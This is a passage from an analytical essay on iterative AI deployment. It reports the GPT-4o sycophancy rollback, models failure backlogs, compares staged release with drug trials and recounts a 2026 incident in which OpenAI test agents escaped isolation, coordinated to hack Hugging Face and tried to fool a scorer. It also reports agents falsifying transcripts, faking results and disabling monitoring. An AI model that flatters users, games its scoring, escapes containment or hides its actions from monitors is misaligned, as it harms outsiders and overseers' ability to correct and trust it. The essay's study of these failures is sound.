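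The essay agrees with Wentworth that people will probably fail if they can't iterate, but objects to treating that inability as fixed. People can make the steps shorter, for example by testing systems that are superhuman in only some respects, where a failure would be survivable. They can also look for methods that are more likely to carry over. Most of this would require competition between companies and countries to ease considerably, which returns the argument to its first premise.

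### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, user feedback helped to make ChatGPT sycophantic, at a time when about 500 million people were using it each week. After an update to GPT-4o, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its chat models partly by having them write responses, scoring these with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal,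 which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless on their own can combine in this way, as an example with invented numbers shows. A user announces a plan to quit a job on impulse. An honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If one change makes approval count for 30% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.1 to 6.2. If a second change raises that to 50%, the flattering reply wins by 7.0 to 6.5. With only the second change, approval would have counted for 20%, and the honest reply would still have won.

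OpenAI's tests before release were mostly favourable. The standard evaluations looked good, and small groups of real users seemed to like the new model in an A/B test comparing versions. The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that this version became the favourite because users came back to it more often. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy.

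According to OpenAI, some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off and worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. The Decoder, however, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI had to choose between its testers' impressions and its measurements, and it launched the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

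The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the early results over the weekend, and by Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the model's system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even small updates with their known limitations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, and says the company would instead give heavy weight to users' long-term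 satisfaction.

The episode closely fits Wentworth's argument about measurement. Users' ratings measured whether people liked an answer. The training and the A/B test both relied on users' approval, so the flattery that the training had rewarded also helped the model do well on the test. Collecting ten times as many ratings would have measured approval more precisely but would not have corrected the mistake.

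### Whether the quick repair supports the other side

Supporters of deployment can also cite this episode. Real use exposed a failure that OpenAI's formal tests had missed, and the company began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. Later models underwent a new test. OpenAI concluded that it could not predict every problem and that real-world use would help it spot subtle ones.

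But OpenAI hardly needed hundreds of millions of users to discover the problem. Its own testers had noticed something wrong before the launch, and it could have tested for sycophancy in the laboratory, since it started building such a test straight afterwards. The launch did show how serious the problem was, and perhaps persuaded managers to take it seriously.

OpenAI could repair the fault quickly because the circumstances were unusual. The flattery appeared suddenly, so users could compare the model with the one they had used a few days earlier, and they knew what to blame. If the flattery had increased by a tenth as much in each of ten updates, there might have been no such outcry. OpenAI also had an older version ready to restore, and ChatGPT had only written text. If an agent had deleted a court summons to please its user, restoring an older model would not bring the summons back.

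Restoring the old version may not have dealt with the cause either. The Decoder reports that the March version had its own problems with sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* traces early signs of trouble to that month, when Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI had some warning, then, weeks before the April launch. The same investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, found that the company "did not see the scale" of disturbing conversations, as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

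Learning from use is harder with those conversations than it was with the flattery, because a person who becomes attached to a delusion may give the chatbot a thumbs-up every day and never report a problem. OpenAI withdrew the obviously absurd update within days, but it did not announce routine tests for the less visible harm until October 2025, about seven months after those emails.

The episode therefore supports using deployment to catch sudden, obvious faults when the developer can reverse them. It also suggests that developers should separate the reports that people read and investigate from the ratings that go straight into training, since thumbs-up ratings had helped create the problem that public complaints later helped OpenAI find.

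### When failures arrive faster than repairs

Even when every failure meets all five conditions, a developer needs time to find and repair it. A simple model, invented here for illustration, shows how the pace of releases matters. Let *a* be the number of new types of failure that arrive each month, as the company adds abilities and users find new uses for them. Let *q* be the fraction of open ones that the company finds and fixes each month. Then:

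**next month's backlog = this month's backlog + a − q × this month's backlog**

The backlog stops growing when the company fixes as many types as arrive (q × backlog = a), so it settles at a/q. If 20 new types arrive each month and the company fixes 40% of the open ones, a backlog that starts at zero reaches 20 after one month, 32 after two and about 48 after six, and approaches 50.

| New types a month (a) | Fraction fixed a month (q) | Backlog settles at |
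|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 50 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 100 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 50 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 100 |
| 80 | 1.0 | 80 |

Doubling the rate of new failures doubles the backlog unless the company also doubles the fraction of open failures it fixes, which can't exceed 100%. At 80 new types of failure a month, the backlog stays above 50 even if the company fixes every failure within a month of its arrival.

The model's assumption that the company always fixes the same fraction of its backlog is optimistic. A team of fixed size might manage only 20 repairs a month. If 40 new types arrived each month, the backlog would grow by 20 a month without limit, from 50 to 170 in half a year.

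Leading AI models are now overtaken much sooner than in 2023, according to figures from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for about a year after March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead then changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus took it, and mid-2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. In seven weeks at q = 0.4, a company would fix about 56% of the failure types present at launch, compared with nearly all of them in a year.

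Epoch's figures show how soon a company that wants to stay in front has to turn to its next release. They cover the whole industry, so they don't show how often any one company releases a model or how many new failures each model brings. A company that loses the lead can keep repairing its model, which many customers continue to use, and a new model may also remove old failures. Trial and repair may eventually solve almost any problem, but companies have a limited number of attempts before the next model changes the problem.

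AI could also speed up the repairs. The research agents that Chen and colleagues tested would raise q for failures that already have a benchmark. In cybersecurity, AI already seems to have made finding faults much faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Most of these flaws presumably existed before anyone found them, so the increase reflects faster discovery rather than worse software. It still creates more work for the people who write and install repairs.

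Hidden failures accumulate even if the repair team keeps up. Suppose nobody notices five of the 20 new types of failure each month. The visible backlog settles at 15/0.4, or about 38, which looks better than the 50 it would reach if every type were noticed. But the company also accumulates 60 hidden types in a year and fixes none of them. If it then stopped adding new abilities for three months, kept up its repairs, and saw no new types, the visible backlog would fall to about 8, but the 60 hidden types would remain.

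## How much deployment the learning requires: internal use and staged release

The developer of the email assistant has many options between releasing it and holding it back, and they differ in how much the developer would learn and how much harm it would risk. Supporters and critics of iterative deployment often argue as if these options didn't exist.

### Five scales of exposure

A developer can widen or narrow an agent's contact with the world along at least five scales.

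| Scale | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 300 employees | A billion customers |
| Permissions | Reading mail | Sending, spending and deleting |
| Duration | One message at a time | Weeks of unbroken work |
| Reversibility | Users can undo every action for a day | Actions take effect at once and for good |
| Monitoring | Staff or software check every session | The company waits for complaints |

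A company can decide how much an AI system is allowed to do separately from how many people use it. It could give the full agent to 300 employees to see how it behaves when it can act, or give the summariser to a billion customers to see what kinds of email people around the world receive. Both are deployment, so a general argument for deployment isn't enough to decide which one a company should try.

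Caution in one aspect of a deployment can compensate for breadth in another. The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button* proposes that companies decide how much autonomy to give an agent based on how easily people can recover from its mistakes.

### How many uses reveal a failure

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3/p independent uses for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs at rate p. The table shows how long that takes if each user makes ten requests a week.

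| Failure rate | Uses needed | 1,000 users | 1 million users | 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days | 3 minutes | Under a second |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | Nearly 6 years | 2 days | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | Over 5,000 years | Nearly 6 years | 2 days |

In ten weeks, a million users make 100 million requests, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 33 million requests. A company that goes straight to a billion users learns mainly about failures rarer than that, and its users suffer heavy harm from the more common ones.

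Suppose the assistant wrongly deletes an important message once in 100,000 requests, and each deletion costs somebody £500. The company needs 300,000 requests to be 95% sure of seeing the fault at least once. 100,000 users would make that many requests in about two days, and the assistant would delete about three messages, costing £1,500 in total. Among a billion users, the same fault would cause 100,000 deletions a week, costing £50 million.

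These figures hold only if somebody notices each failure. If people notice only one deletion in ten, the company needs ten times as many requests, so better monitoring can substitute for more users. A company that checks every session in a trial of 10,000 people would find the fault about as quickly as one that relies on complaints from 100,000.

Some failures can be found with few or no users, because testers who have thought of a rare situation, such as a court summons, can write their own examples of it. Other failures depend on how long the model works, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. A billion two-minute tasks would not reveal a fault that appears only after two days of continuous work, but a few dozen employees giving the model long tasks might.

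Breadth matters most for situations that nobody has thought of, and for effects that arise only when many people use an agent at once, such as competition among booking agents. It also matters for small changes in how often common events occur. If 1% of people miss a tax deadline in a normal year and the assistant raises this to 1.1%, no single case looks suspicious. A conventional statistical test would need about 160,000 users and as many comparable non-users for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A company that released the assistant to everyone at once would have no non-users for comparison.

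### The attack on Hugging Face

An agent can be dangerous even if its developer only uses it internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during internal tests.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company ran the tests in isolated computing environments and switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol.

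From 8 July, agents running on these models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems, though no person had told them to attack the company. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the company had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how to fool the software that scored the test.

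Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had also misunderstood the scoring. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted, so the attack did not improve their results.

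The tests had no customers, but they were broad on the other scales. OpenAI ran many agents, allowed them a great deal of reasoning, gave them a hacking task and reduced their safeguards. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed that hundreds would cooperate. A laboratory can therefore discover some of the failures that come with scale before it has any customers, but it has to contain those failures.

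### Two months of warnings

OpenAI had several earlier chances to learn from its agents' behaviour. An agent first messaged other agents on 12 May, during a training run, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, and resumed the tests two days later.

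The agents escaped again the next day. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's systems flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after the escape. On 20 July, nine days after the breach began, OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible, and it announced this publicly a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the earlier signs and failed to act on others.

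In a small internal deployment, as in a public one, developers learn from a failure only if somebody recognises it and reports it. One OpenAI team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know how significant the board was.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and replayed the records of the incident through the new system. The system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But a replay of a known incident is an easy test, and OpenAI had already used its investigation to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the extra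 monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

Monitors can also be wrong about what they read. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them. Wijk said the agents' own reasoning often swayed the AI tools his team used for its analysis, The Indian Express reports in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI limited the investigation mainly to the week of the attack, and the three researchers spent only six days on its premises.

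### Breaches at other companies

On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had also broken into outside systems during tests. Three companies were affected, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches dated back to April, so the earliest occurred at least three months before the announcement.

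Meta also disclosed an incident that summer. According to The Business Times, the models at both Anthropic and Meta had internet access because someone had misconfigured the test environment. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got past a barrier that was in place. Better configuration would help prevent mistakes like those at Anthropic and Meta, but OpenAI's case suggests that a capable enough model may also get past a correctly configured barrier.

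ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and that the attack on Hugging Face was entirely foreseeable. It also alleges that the company's agents gained access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

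No court has tested any of these allegations, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also quotes him as saying OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem.

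The two sides disagree on at least one fact. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says that its own alert came first and that it informed Hugging Face.

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because the public doesn't know what counted as a loss of control or how many tests OpenAI ran. Some cases may have been as brief as a single forbidden connection. Whatever the figure means, the suit could affect companies' incentives. California wants the court to treat risky testing as a public nuisance and make OpenAI give up profits from it. If the state wins, companies would have to consider the cost of harm to outsiders before they release anything.

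### From research settings to released products

The summer's incidents support two competing arguments. The first is that narrow use was not safe either. A prototype that no customer could buy harmed Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part in a test. People who favour iterative deployment can reasonably say that withholding a model doesn't by itself protect the public, especially if a company's most capable models run with the fewest safeguards.

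The second argument is that these were research settings, so they reveal little about released products. OpenAI had asked the models to hack something, and had removed protections that its customers' agents have, including automatic review of their actions. The company says the safeguards in its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. California similarly alleges that OpenAI protects its released models but deliberately removes those protections during experiments. If that is true, nobody can use how often tests went wrong to estimate how often a product will misbehave.

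This second argument is convincing about rates of harm but less so about the models' tendencies. Reduced safeguards explain why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they tried to cheat. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that the training had then reinforced it. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. Similar training could produce a similar tendency in a product, and the safeguards would then have to catch the resulting behaviour.

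Ordinary work also provides some evidence. In May 2026, METR published a study of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as the Associated Press notes in its account of the lawsuit. Neither report gives a rate, but employees' use of agents resembles customers' use more closely than a hacking test does.

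### Releases to selected customers

In 2026, companies also limited who could use some of their most capable models. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, and Google restricted that of Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI offered the public a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests and kept the fuller abilities for approved users. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI later opened GPT-6 Cyber to customers in a programme named Daybreak Red, after the model had found 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser.

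Restrictions of this kind mainly keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. They offer less protection against an agent that exceeds its instructions, which can also happen when the customer is approved. Security specialists are probably better than most people at noticing such behaviour and recovering from it, which makes them good early users. But their work is so unlike everyone else's that a model could serve them well for months and still mishandle a family's shared inbox.

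A company also learns little from a restricted release if it widens access on a fixed date. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it began with selected organisations and planned to reach paying ChatGPT users within days. Common failures can appear in that time, but not those that take a month of continuous use to develop.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argue that a future with broadly distributed power is safer, because more people can help society withstand and recover from disruption. This reason for broad release doesn't depend on finding failures. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes their comparison with cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people went on driving. A small trial can't give a whole society practice at adapting in this way. But people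 can practise with the drafter before they have the full agent, so the argument is stronger for having many users than for granting wide permissions.

### OpenAI's stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company can use it. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

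OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, when it is least sure of the model's alignment. Later, employees can give the model access to more of the internet, the company's chat system, its code and its internal infrastructure, as IT之家 reports, so OpenAI depends more on alignment and on controls around the model. Internal deployment therefore has few users but can involve very wide permissions. An agent with access to a developer's own infrastructure could do more damage than the same agent with access only to a customer's inbox.

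OpenAI has also moved some safeguards earlier in development. Its 2025 framework required safeguards against severe harm before release for models with "High" capabilities, and during development as well for models with "Critical" capabilities. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have access to tools. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to IT之家.

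### A comparison with drug trials

New medicines also reach the public in stages. In the United States, a phase 1 trial usually involves 20 to 100 people and is mainly meant to find a safe dose. As many as several hundred patients receive the drug in phase 2, and between about 300 and 3,000 in phase 3. Drug trials and the staged release of AI agents differ in the evidence required, in who decides whether to move to the next stage, and in whether a competitor can skip a stage.

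A drug company has to show laboratory and animal results before it can test a drug on people, and it specifies in advance what each trial will measure. OpenAI asks whether its combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access, which leaves more to judgement. It is working towards "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough, but calls them "an aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines OpenAI published in September cover only reinforcement learning training, not internal or external deployment.

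A drug regulator can halt a trial and decides whether the company may sell the drug. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees those decisions. In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), but it still decides whether to release the model. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. For example, Apollo can publish its conclusions, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.

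A drug company can't skip phase 3 to beat a rival to market, because the law forbids it to sell the drug without approval. Regulators sometimes approve a drug early on partial evidence and require further trials, but the company can't make that decision itself. American AI developers face no such barrier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the press after the Hugging Face attack that there was "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing". A developer that adds a careful stage may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't, as in the game between two firms.

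Even strict drug trials can miss side effects that show up in wider use. By the rule of three, a side effect that appears in none of 3,000 patients may still affect one in 1,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval. Some harms also appear only after long use. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a long trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes after 18 months of treatment.

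AI companies could complete their stages much faster than drug companies, because software produces evidence quickly. If 10,000 volunteers each received 50 messages a day, an email assistant would handle 3 million messages in six days. But the evidence would go out of date with each new model, whereas pharmacies sell the same drug that the company tested.

The comparison with drug testing is weakest at the start of the process. An untested drug harms no one while it is in storage, and the first people it can harm are volunteers who know they are taking a risk. But OpenAI's agents harmed an outside company before they left the laboratory. Research on dangerous viruses is a closer match for that stage, because its safety rules apply to the laboratory itself, whether or not anyone plans to sell the result.
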